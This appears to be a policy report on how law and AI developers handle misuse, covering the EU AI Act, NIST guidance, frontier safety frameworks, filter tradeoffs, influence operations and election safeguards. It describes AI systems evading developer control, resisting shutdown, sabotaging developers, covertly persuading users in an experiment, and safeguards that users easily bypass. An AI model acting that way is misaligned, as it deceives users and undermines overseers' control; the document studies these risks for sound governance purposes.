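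On the broad reading, misuse counts if it is foreseeable, whatever the reason for it. It is easy to foresee, for example, that some people will use a voice-cloning tool for fraud. The same definition appears almost word for word in the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted to make digital products more secure. It would be strange for a security law to use a term that excluded everyone with bad intentions, although that law also has separate requirements for dealing with attackers. The drafting history doesn't settle the matter. An earlier draft in the Digital Policy Alert database tied misuse to the provider's instructions, but it didn't mention motive either.

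The best evidence for the broad reading is recital 12 of the Omnibus, which says that foreseeable misuse includes "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". People who circumvent a filter do so deliberately. A recital isn't binding, and this one concerns only the new bans. But Article 3(13) defines the term once for the whole Act, and it would be odd for the definition to include deliberate wrongdoers in Article 5 and exclude them in Article 9.

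The broad reading is therefore more convincing, but there should be a limit on how much effort by users a provider must anticipate. A provider should expect users to rephrase a refused request or try a trick circulating online, but not to rebuild the model. This limit matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mantzarlis found that at least two nudifier sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites are responsible for what they offer. Whether the model's supplier shares the blame would depend partly on how much the sites had to change the model.

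Even on the broad reading, the Act does not require the same safeguards in every case. The new bans list training a model to refuse harmful requests as one possible safeguard. For high-risk systems, recital 65 of the 2024 Act says that providers should not have to give the system additional training to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so. The supplier of the police tool would have to consider misuse by the stalking officer and take feasible steps against it, such as requiring a case number and keeping logs. On the narrow reading, the supplier could leave the police to deal with that misuse.

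## How do AI developers manage misuse by their users?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse, but they largely have to work out how for themselves. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) gives developers of large general-purpose models a more detailed method. "Dual-use" means that a model has ordinary uses but could also help someone do serious harm. The guidance covers only deliberate misuse and excludes accidents in a footnote, so its approach is nearly the opposite of frameworks that treat misuse as another kind of fault.

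The guidance is voluntary and unfinished. The institute, a part of NIST that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), revised its first draft after more than 70 experts commented on it. The comment period for the second draft closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert lists no later step.

### Starting from the adversary

Suppose a company plans to train a model that will be good at finding software flaws. Security teams want such a model so they can fix the flaws, and criminals want it so they can break in.

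Before training starts, the company should predict what the model will be able to do, mainly by studying similar models already in use. It should then write *threat profiles*. Each names an actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. One profile might describe a small gang that wants a ransom from a hospital. The gang has to find a security flaw, write code to exploit it, get into the network, lock the files and collect the money. The model would help a great deal with finding the flaw and writing the code, but hardly at all with collecting the money. A hostile government would use the same ability differently, so the company should write a separate profile for it.

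An AI developer estimates how likely each harm from misuse is and how bad it would be. It counts only the *marginal risk*, meaning the risk the model adds beyond that of tools malicious users already have. It then chooses safeguards for each of the model's dangerous abilities and decides in advance what it will do if they prove too weak. The developer chooses how much risk to tolerate, as in NIST's general framework.

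The next objective is to protect the model from theft. Anyone who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run it without the developer's monitoring. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that employees could steal the weights and suggests requiring two people to approve access. It also says that a company should stop or change development of a model if the model's safety depends on secrecy and the company can't secure it.

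To measure the risk of misuse, testers first try to draw out the model's full capabilities, because a weaker effort would underestimate them. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. The team should know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker would, and if it has less time or money than an attacker, the company should make its task easier to compensate.

The company decides whether to release a model based on the risk that remains after safeguards. It should leave a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after the release. If the risk is too high, it can delay the release or start with a small group, such as security professionals who will use the model to fix flaws. After release, it should monitor for misuse, practise its emergency response, pay outsiders who report weaknesses and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. It should also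 publish what it did and share verified cases of misuse with other developers.

Unlike the EU's 2020 assessment list, this guidance calls on companies to act on the risks they find. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that its advice has limits. It calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and says few techniques exist for testing them under realistic conditions. Companies also struggle to imitate attackers, partly because some realistic tests would be dangerous or harm real people.

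### How likely is a particular misuse?

A threat profile is speculative until someone finds evidence for it. In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry propose three questions about any system and any malicious use. *Plausibility* is whether the system can do the task at all, which a single demonstration can settle. *Performance* is how well it does the task, ideally compared with the alternatives. *Observed use* is whether people use it that way.

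AI developers can differ widely in how they manage misuse. American and British government testers asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so such an attack is plausible. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST. A criminal might still prefer Kimi K3, because a weaker model that complies can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The test can't show whether any criminals have chosen it for that reason.

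Observed use is the most convincing of the three kinds of evidence, but it comes late and depends on somebody noticing. A developer can reasonably wait for it before restricting a tool that might help people write fake reviews, but has to act on plausibility and performance alone to prevent the first case of an AI-assisted biological weapon.

### What a filter costs honest users

The central difficulty is that measures that stop harmful uses usually stop some legitimate ones too, which Anderljung and Hazell call the *misuse-use tradeoff*. They accept restrictions on a capability when the potential harm is high, other measures aren't enough and the restriction can be narrow.

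In a hypothetical example, an AI company receives a million requests a day about software flaws, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the honest ones. That is 95 malicious requests and 9,999 honest ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are honest.

| Filter | Malicious requests blocked, of 100 | Honest requests blocked | Honest requests blocked for each malicious one |
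|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: blocks 95% of malicious and 1% of honest requests | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Stricter: blocks 99% and 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 505 |
| Standard, with a second check that confirms 90% of the malicious blocks and 2% of the honest ones | About 86 | 200 | 2.3 |

The standard filter is worth having if stopping one malicious request matters more than inconveniencing 105 honest users. That is easily true when the request is for help with a weapon, but probably not when it is for help with a rude email. If half the blocked malicious users get the same help from another model, the filter prevents only half as much harm, and the threshold rises to about 210 honest users.

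Moving from the standard filter to the stricter one stops four more malicious requests but blocks 39,996 more honest ones, or about 10,000 for each extra malicious request stopped. The averages are misleading because they show the stricter filter blocking only five times as many honest requests per malicious request stopped. The second check lets through nine or ten malicious requests that the standard filter would have stopped, but spares almost 9,800 honest users. That may be a good tradeoff for ransomware. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the company might accept the stricter filter instead.

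Anthropic (2026) described a similar arrangement in plans from October 2024, in which a small, cheap model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model. The plans also allowed looser safeguards for vetted customers. These exemptions improve the tradeoff by letting verified biologists, for example, keep working, but they also give wrongdoers a reason to pose as biologists.

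AI companies sometimes allow no exemptions from a safeguard. In December 2026 Anthropic banned the use of its models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, and its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* applies the new safeguards even to customers in its verification programme for security work. The company expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but warns that they may block legitimate work in number theory and on the design of new cryptography. A few mathematicians could therefore be affected much more than most users.

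### Misuse beside loss of control

The largest developers have their own frameworks for severe risks, including misuse and loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. These frameworks set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, treats misuse and loss of control as risks that depend on developers' choices.

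Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) has four thresholds. A model crosses the first weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, higher weapons threshold if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need for a new weapon. The other two thresholds concern misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

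OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High level of capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI lists safeguards against malicious users separately from those against a misaligned model, which is sensible because filtering users' requests does little to stop a model from sabotaging its developer.

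Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Its current version, 3.1, also has lower levels for tracking a model's progress. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes that change but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to anyone else.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Providers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must set and justify their own risk levels in advance, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The European Commission's AI Office can question that judgment, which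 makes the Code stronger than a company's internal commitment.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers both misuse and loss of control in its definition of *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

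The part about unsupervised cyberattacks applies whether a criminal started the attack or the model acted on its own, so it avoids the problem of intent. But it seems to leave out attacks in which a criminal closely supervises the model throughout, even though they would harm a hospital just as much.

| Framework | Misuse | Loss of control | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned AI; automated research | Safeguards and a published argument about the risk |
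| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release, or during development at the higher level |
| Google | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Misalignment and automated AI research, now one category | Safeguards and internal review |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Loss of control | The provider must judge the risk acceptable, and the AI Office can object |
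| SB 53 | Expert help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes | Evading control; unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents |

Company policy and law have influenced each other. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, points out that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and for European rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet the Californian and EU requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also covers legal compliance in separate documents, and it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without SB 53's numerical thresholds.

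### What happens at a threshold?

A threshold has little effect if a company can cross it without changing what it does. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its earlier policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

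The company's reason is that if a careful developer pauses, it could leave the field to careless ones. This describes the competition fairly and fits what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk. The same reasoning also lets a company cite its rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to tolerate more risk itself. If a risk report relies heavily on such a comparison, Anthropic requires approval from its board and an independent trust. Anthropic will also delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

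A company can do more than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

### Usage policies, bans and threat reports

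Most misuse falls far below a catastrophic threshold. Developers deal with it through usage policies, the rules customers accept when they sign up. These policies cover a much wider range of harm than the frontier frameworks do, including fraud, harassment and covert political influence. Anthropic's policy also restricts surveillance and censorship. A company that finds a violation can warn the user, or limit or close the account.

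Some companies publish reports on the misuse they find. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting in February 2024. The networks' activities included scams, hacking, covert influence campaigns and attempts by authoritarian governments to control people. The following month Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them, with the model doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected.

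These reports are the best evidence available on Goldstein and Sastry's third question, but it is hard to use them to measure how much misuse occurs. A rise in bans can mean more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot see the cases they missed.

In a case much like the protest list, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for discussion of protests in Western countries. The users claimed the tool sent reports to Chinese security services, and they had asked ChatGPT for help with its code and sales pitches. By enforcing a usage policy, a developer can therefore catch people who are building tools for repression, provided they do some of the work on its servers. OpenAI's investigators thought the tool itself ran at least partly on Llama,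 an open-weight model from Meta, which OpenAI couldn't switch off.

### When the developer can't take the model back

Many of the safeguards described so far work only when the developer runs the model and can scan requests, keep logs, close accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. The developer can do none of this for copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves, and further training may remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore suggests that developers first offer a model through their own service and publish the weights only after watching how people use it.

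A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, by removing cyberattack material from its training before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's test of how well models can exploit real software flaws.

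| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. A likely reason is that breaking software takes much the same knowledge as writing it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and Moonshot could hardly have removed everything useful to a hacker without ruining the model for programmers. Removal probably works better for skills that depend on specialised knowledge, as some weapons work does.

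The release's marginal risk looks fairly low, because a criminal could already download a DeepSeek model that did better on the same test. But each new open-weight model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases that each add a little risk can add up to a great deal, with no single developer responsible for most of it. Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for deciding whether one company's restraint would achieve anything, but a bad one for deciding how much risk the public should bear.

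### What the thresholds leave out

The frontier frameworks mainly cover mass casualties, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, despite the company's work on hacking. The frameworks differ on persuasion. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes how Google tracks "harmful manipulation", while Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

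None of the three companies has a threshold for repression by a paying customer. The protest list would not qualify under OpenAI's framework, which requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The list is certainly plausible, and once the police have the names, the marchers can't take them back. But OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and exposing 10,000 marchers may cause neither. The harm is also arguably not new, since police could make such lists before AI, only more slowly. SB 53's definition would exclude the list too, and it expressly exempts lawful activity by the federal government.

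The EU Code covers a wider range of risks. Besides the four compulsory ones, providers must look for others that could damage fundamental rights or society on a large scale. A general-purpose model that made it cheap to watch a whole population could qualify. A single police force's face-recognition tool would not, because it isn't a general-purpose model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also leaves smaller, specialised models out of its guidance.

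A good argument for keeping these frameworks narrow is that a company that had to write a threshold for every serious wrong might do none of them well, and that courts can't undo a pandemic. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, adding that its usage policy and research on social effects deal with other concerns. But the company has published thresholds for weapons and reports regularly on how well its safeguards meet them, while it enforces its rules on repression privately and can rewrite or waive them. A government customer may have the bargaining power to ask for such a change or waiver.

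Anthropic's policy treats a developer's own leaders as a possible threat. For AI that automates research, it recommends that developers make sure even malicious insiders with the highest level of access can't use it to cause catastrophic harm. The controls would apply to employees "up to and including the company’s CEO". If a police force applied the same rule to its chief, its threat model would cover the protest list. For now, though, the passage is a recommendation to the industry, and it covers only catastrophic harm and the companies that build AI, not the customers who buy it.

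## How well do the rules cover political manipulation?

Political manipulation is harder to regulate than help with making nerve gas because a rule can't define it by content alone. The same sentence can be honest campaigning or manipulation, depending on whether it is true, who is behind it and whether they hide their part in it.

### One message from three sources

Suppose a city is about to vote on a road toll, and residents keep reading that it will cost the average commuter €600 a year. In the first case (the campaign chatbot), a group that opposes the toll puts a chatbot on its website, with a notice saying that it is an AI system and that the group pays for it. In the second (the fake citizens), a car-park company hires a consultant who uses a language model to run 500 social-media accounts that pose as residents. In the third (the outrage feed), a social network ranks posts by how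 many comments they are likely to attract. Angry posts about the toll attract the most, so residents see little else, although nobody at the network has any interest in the vote.

If the €600 figure is correct, the campaign chatbot is ordinary politics. The fake citizens are still manipulation, because readers will take the 500 accounts as evidence of what their real neighbours think. If the real figure is €200 and the group knows it, the chatbot is manipulation too, despite the notice. A rule that only prohibits false claims would therefore miss the fake citizens when the figure is correct, and a rule that only requires disclosure would still allow the chatbot to lie.

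The outrage feed passes both tests. The residents are real, they mean what they write, and the network may publish its ranking method. The feed could still distort the debate more than 500 fake accounts would. But manipulation implies somebody is trying to influence people, so it makes more sense to call this unintended harm.

### How persuasive is AI?

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Among 2,306 Americans, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about ten points. Video adverts typically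 produce smaller shifts.

The models' arguments relied mainly on factual claims, some of which were wrong. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A group that wanted an honest campaign chatbot could therefore mislead voters by accident.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults, found that talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points more than reading a message it had written. This effect was 41% larger, which implies that the conversations moved opinions by about ten points in total. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models are now more persuasive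 than skilled human persuaders in text conversations.

In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked with a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. But how much a version of the conversation changed opinions did not predict how many signatures it won, so these opinion shifts may be a poor guide to what people do on election day.

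Experiments of this kind also start with a political conversation that the researchers have arranged. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use instead. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states, who spent a month getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

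Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts are equivalent to changes in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points. A one-point shift could decide a close election, but the margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so there may have been no shift.

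One obstacle was that, after five weeks, the policy had come up in conversation for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never had a conversation that mentioned it. Low exposure explains only part of the gap, however. If the covert arguments affected only the 60% who encountered them, the average effect on those people was about 0.057 standard deviations, only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

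Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their conclusion is convincing for a policy few people bring up, but less so for an election, when many users will ask about the candidates. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version instructed to present social media favourably shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore shift opinions once the user has raised the subject.

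The company that runs a chatbot is in the best position to add such a slant. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the subject was so out of place. A slight bias in answers about a candidate would have been harder to notice.

### What have real operations achieved?

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) reports that they placed almost 100 of these articles in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) adds that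 the network posted more after war broke out between the United States and Iran that year.

The Russian operation relied much less on AI-written propaganda. It set up a Latin American research organisation, the Social Research Center, fronted by an invented manager. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local staff did genuine research for the centre and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior. Labelling AI-generated text would not have exposed the centre, because much of what it published was its employees' honest work and the deception was about who controlled it.

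Neither operation's effect on public opinion is clear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian one Category 5, the highest rating it has given, on a six-category scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The first five influence operations that OpenAI described, in May 2024, were all rated Category 2 or lower. But the scale doesn't measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, and some of the evidence of success comes from what the operators told their superior, whom they had reason to impress. R Street's *AI and Elections* judges that AI affected the 2024 elections far less than people had feared.

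A network of fake people that operated without human direction would be a larger threat. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warned of groups of AI agents that imitate human communities. A follow-up from October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, defines a swarm by its many persistent identities, which coordinate, divide up tasks and adapt to the response. It finds "no clear evidence" so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

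Schroeder and colleagues expect the first operations to be mixed, with people providing strategy and local knowledge and using models for volume and translation. They cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, and an experiment that detected no loss of credibility among readers. This kind of operation is more like the consultant with 500 accounts than a machine acting alone.

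Fake citizens can also do harm without persuading anyone directly. In the African countries that Schroeder and colleagues study, journalists and officials are among the minority who are online, and they may mistake an invented consensus for public opinion and repeat it on the radio. Persuasion experiments don't measure this harm, because they test whether a model can change the mind of the person it is talking to. The small effect of covert persuasion is therefore weak evidence that fake citizens are harmless.

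### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act covers both fake accounts that pose as citizens and feeds that promote outrage. Under Article 34, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year any actual or foreseeable negative effects of their services on elections and civic debate, intended or not. They must examine their recommender systems and any "intentional manipulation" of the service, including through fake or automated accounts. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Independent auditors check compliance, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

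The Romanian presidential election of 2024 shows why it helps to assess deliberate misuse and unintended harm together. A little-known candidate won the first round after a surge of support on TikTok, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result. That December the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its recommender system and the risk of coordinated manipulation. If fake accounts post comments to make a video look popular, the recommender may show it to millions of real people. An assessment of only the fake accounts or only the recommender would miss this interaction.

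The Act has two main weaknesses here. It doesn't define a negative effect on civic debate, so a platform can describe an angry feed as lively discussion. It also applies these duties only to very large services, which excludes the car-park company, the consultant and the small news outlets that published the Iranian articles.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, sets rules for the people who pay for adverts. A political advert must carry a label naming its sponsor, and a notice must give further details, such as how much the sponsor spent. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to target them online, and may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political adverts in the three months before a vote.

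The campaign chatbot would probably have to carry such a label. The fake citizens would break the law because the car-park company is secretly paying for messages designed to influence a vote. The outrage feed falls outside the regulation because nobody pays residents for their angry posts and the rules exempt personal opinions.

Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU in 2025, citing the burden of the new regulation. Honest campaigns therefore lost their largest source of labelled advertising. The withdrawal did not affect people who run fake accounts, because they were never going to buy labelled adverts.

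The AI Act adds less for now. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI system. The Act's ban on manipulation can apply because of a technique's "objective, or the effect", but it also requires significant harm, which is hard to show for one misled voter. Systems intended to influence how people vote are high-risk, but the rules for them don't apply until December 2027. The opponents of the toll will have to follow these rules if they build their own chatbot. The rules would also cover the consultant's software, but a consultant who is hiding a client is unlikely to file the required paperwork.

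### Election deepfakes and free speech in the United States

American states have concentrated on deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, video or audio of real people. More than half have passed laws on election deepfakes. Most of these laws require a label or forbid deceptive fakes in the period before a vote.

California's experience shows how hard it is to draft such a law. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody advert in which a cloned voice made Kamala Harris appear to mock her own candidacy. California then passed a law against "materially deceptive" election content, which allowed parody only if it carried a label in text as large as the largest on the screen. The label would have filled the frame of Kohls's video. Judge John Mendez suspended most of the law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a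 companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

By contrast, a federal appeals court refused in 2025 to suspend Minnesota's law, but on procedural grounds, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the law violates free speech. The Supreme Court has held since 2012 that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, so a state that wants to ban political deepfakes has to show more than that they are untrue.

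Even a deepfake law that survived a court challenge would not cover any part of the road-toll example. The campaign chatbot and the fake citizens use text, the residents they imitate are fictional, and the outrage feed consists of real posts.

### What do company safeguards stop?

The state laws punish people who spread fakes, but AI companies can refuse to make them. In *The Second AI Election*, an article in the online journal Just Security, Norden and Harris (2026) report that tests of six popular models found that users could easily bypass the models' election safeguards.

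The Brennan Center for Justice, where Norden works, published more detailed results from a study it ran between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims to six chatbots. All six disputed every claim, even under repeated questioning. But half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

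Errors like these matter more when someone asks where to vote. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that American voting rules vary by state, and often by county, and can change between elections. A chatbot that gives outdated rules could cause someone to lose their vote, even if nobody intended it.

The safeguards were much better at correcting mistaken users than at stopping people who wanted to deceive others. Every image, audio and video generator the Brennan Center tested produced convincing fakes, including a government memo about millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter-registration drive. Most chatbots failed to recognise AI-generated pictures, even ones they had made.

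The researchers repeated the image tests in October, weeks before the midterm elections. Only one company had really improved, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). Ahmed reports that ChatGPT now answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. Google's Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's model produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

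California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires companies to embed information about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools. But a company's tool does not have to read the information other companies embed, and chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images in a test after the law took effect.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025 and deals with it through usage rules and account bans, while Google's framework still tracks harmful manipulation. But OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation, so the practical difference is smaller than it looks.

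Google's threshold concerns how far a model could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. That is worth measuring, since a single open conversation can influence people. But the eight-week experiment suggests that much of the risk depends on whether an operator can draw people into a conversation, which a test of the model won't reveal.

Usage policies deal with the operator more directly, though sometimes bluntly. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans all political campaigning, so the toll's opponents couldn't run even an honest chatbot on its models. Anthropic has tested how its models respond to both legitimate and illegitimate election requests, including requests to run a campaign autonomously, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Testing both is better, because a model that refused every political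 request would look perfectly safe if tested only on illegitimate ones.

| Rules | Campaign chatbot | Fake citizens | Outrage feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Outside its election duties on the group's own website | Very large platforms must assess and reduce the risk | Very large platforms must assess and reduce the risk |
| EU political advertising rules | Probably needs a label naming the sponsor | Illegal, because the sponsor is hidden | Not covered |
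| EU AI Act | Must disclose that it is AI; high-risk rules from December 2027 | The same high-risk rules, which the operator will probably ignore | Probably not covered |
| US state deepfake laws | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI's usage policy | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered |

### Should rules target content or concealment?

Broad rules against manipulation can silence people who are doing nothing wrong. Kohls's video was political satire, which courts protect strongly. A platform facing a large fine for harm to "civic debate" may also find it safer to remove a heated argument than to defend it. And somebody has to decide which claims are false, a power that is especially dangerous when held by officials running for re-election.

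One reply is that rules can target concealment and fake identity rather than content. The EU already uses a concept along these lines, "foreign information manipulation and interference", which Schroeder and colleagues explain refers to intentional, coordinated patterns of behaviour and doesn't depend solely on whether each message is true. Similarly, a Californian law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. Under such a rule, it is enough to show that the 500 residents don't exist, and nobody needs to work out what the toll would really cost.

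This is the better basis for a rule, but it needs an exception for anonymity. In 1995 the US Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. People who criticise a powerful employer or government often have good reasons to hide their names. A workable rule would let one person write under a pseudonym but forbid one person to pose as 500, or a paid campaigner to pose as an unpaid neighbour.

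Coordination alone is not a reliable sign of manipulation either. In Mali and Ethiopia, activists, officials and people living abroad all take part in organised online campaigns, and Schroeder and colleagues describe the boundary between civic participation and coordinated influence as increasingly porous. A platform that removed every group of accounts posting the same slogan would remove real movements too. To avoid this, platforms need evidence that one operator controls the accounts, such as shared devices or payments, which outsiders can rarely access.

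Disclosure also gives voters limited protection. Participants in the election experiments knew the model would try to persuade them, and it still changed their minds. With a notice on the campaign chatbot, residents know whose arguments they are reading, but they can still believe a false figure. Opponents can at least see what the group is claiming and answer it. The outrage feed conceals nothing, so a rule against concealment would not apply to it. Changing the feed means changing how the network ranks posts, and among these rules only the Digital Services Act requires a platform to consider doing so.

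## What happens when the misuser is a government?

Rules on political manipulation depend on a government that wants to enforce them, but in cases of repression the government may be the wrongdoer. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use face recognition to identify attendees, who faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The law authorized the police to draw up something very like the protest list. Huge crowds marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later announced that they would not fine them, though nothing in the software had protected the marchers.

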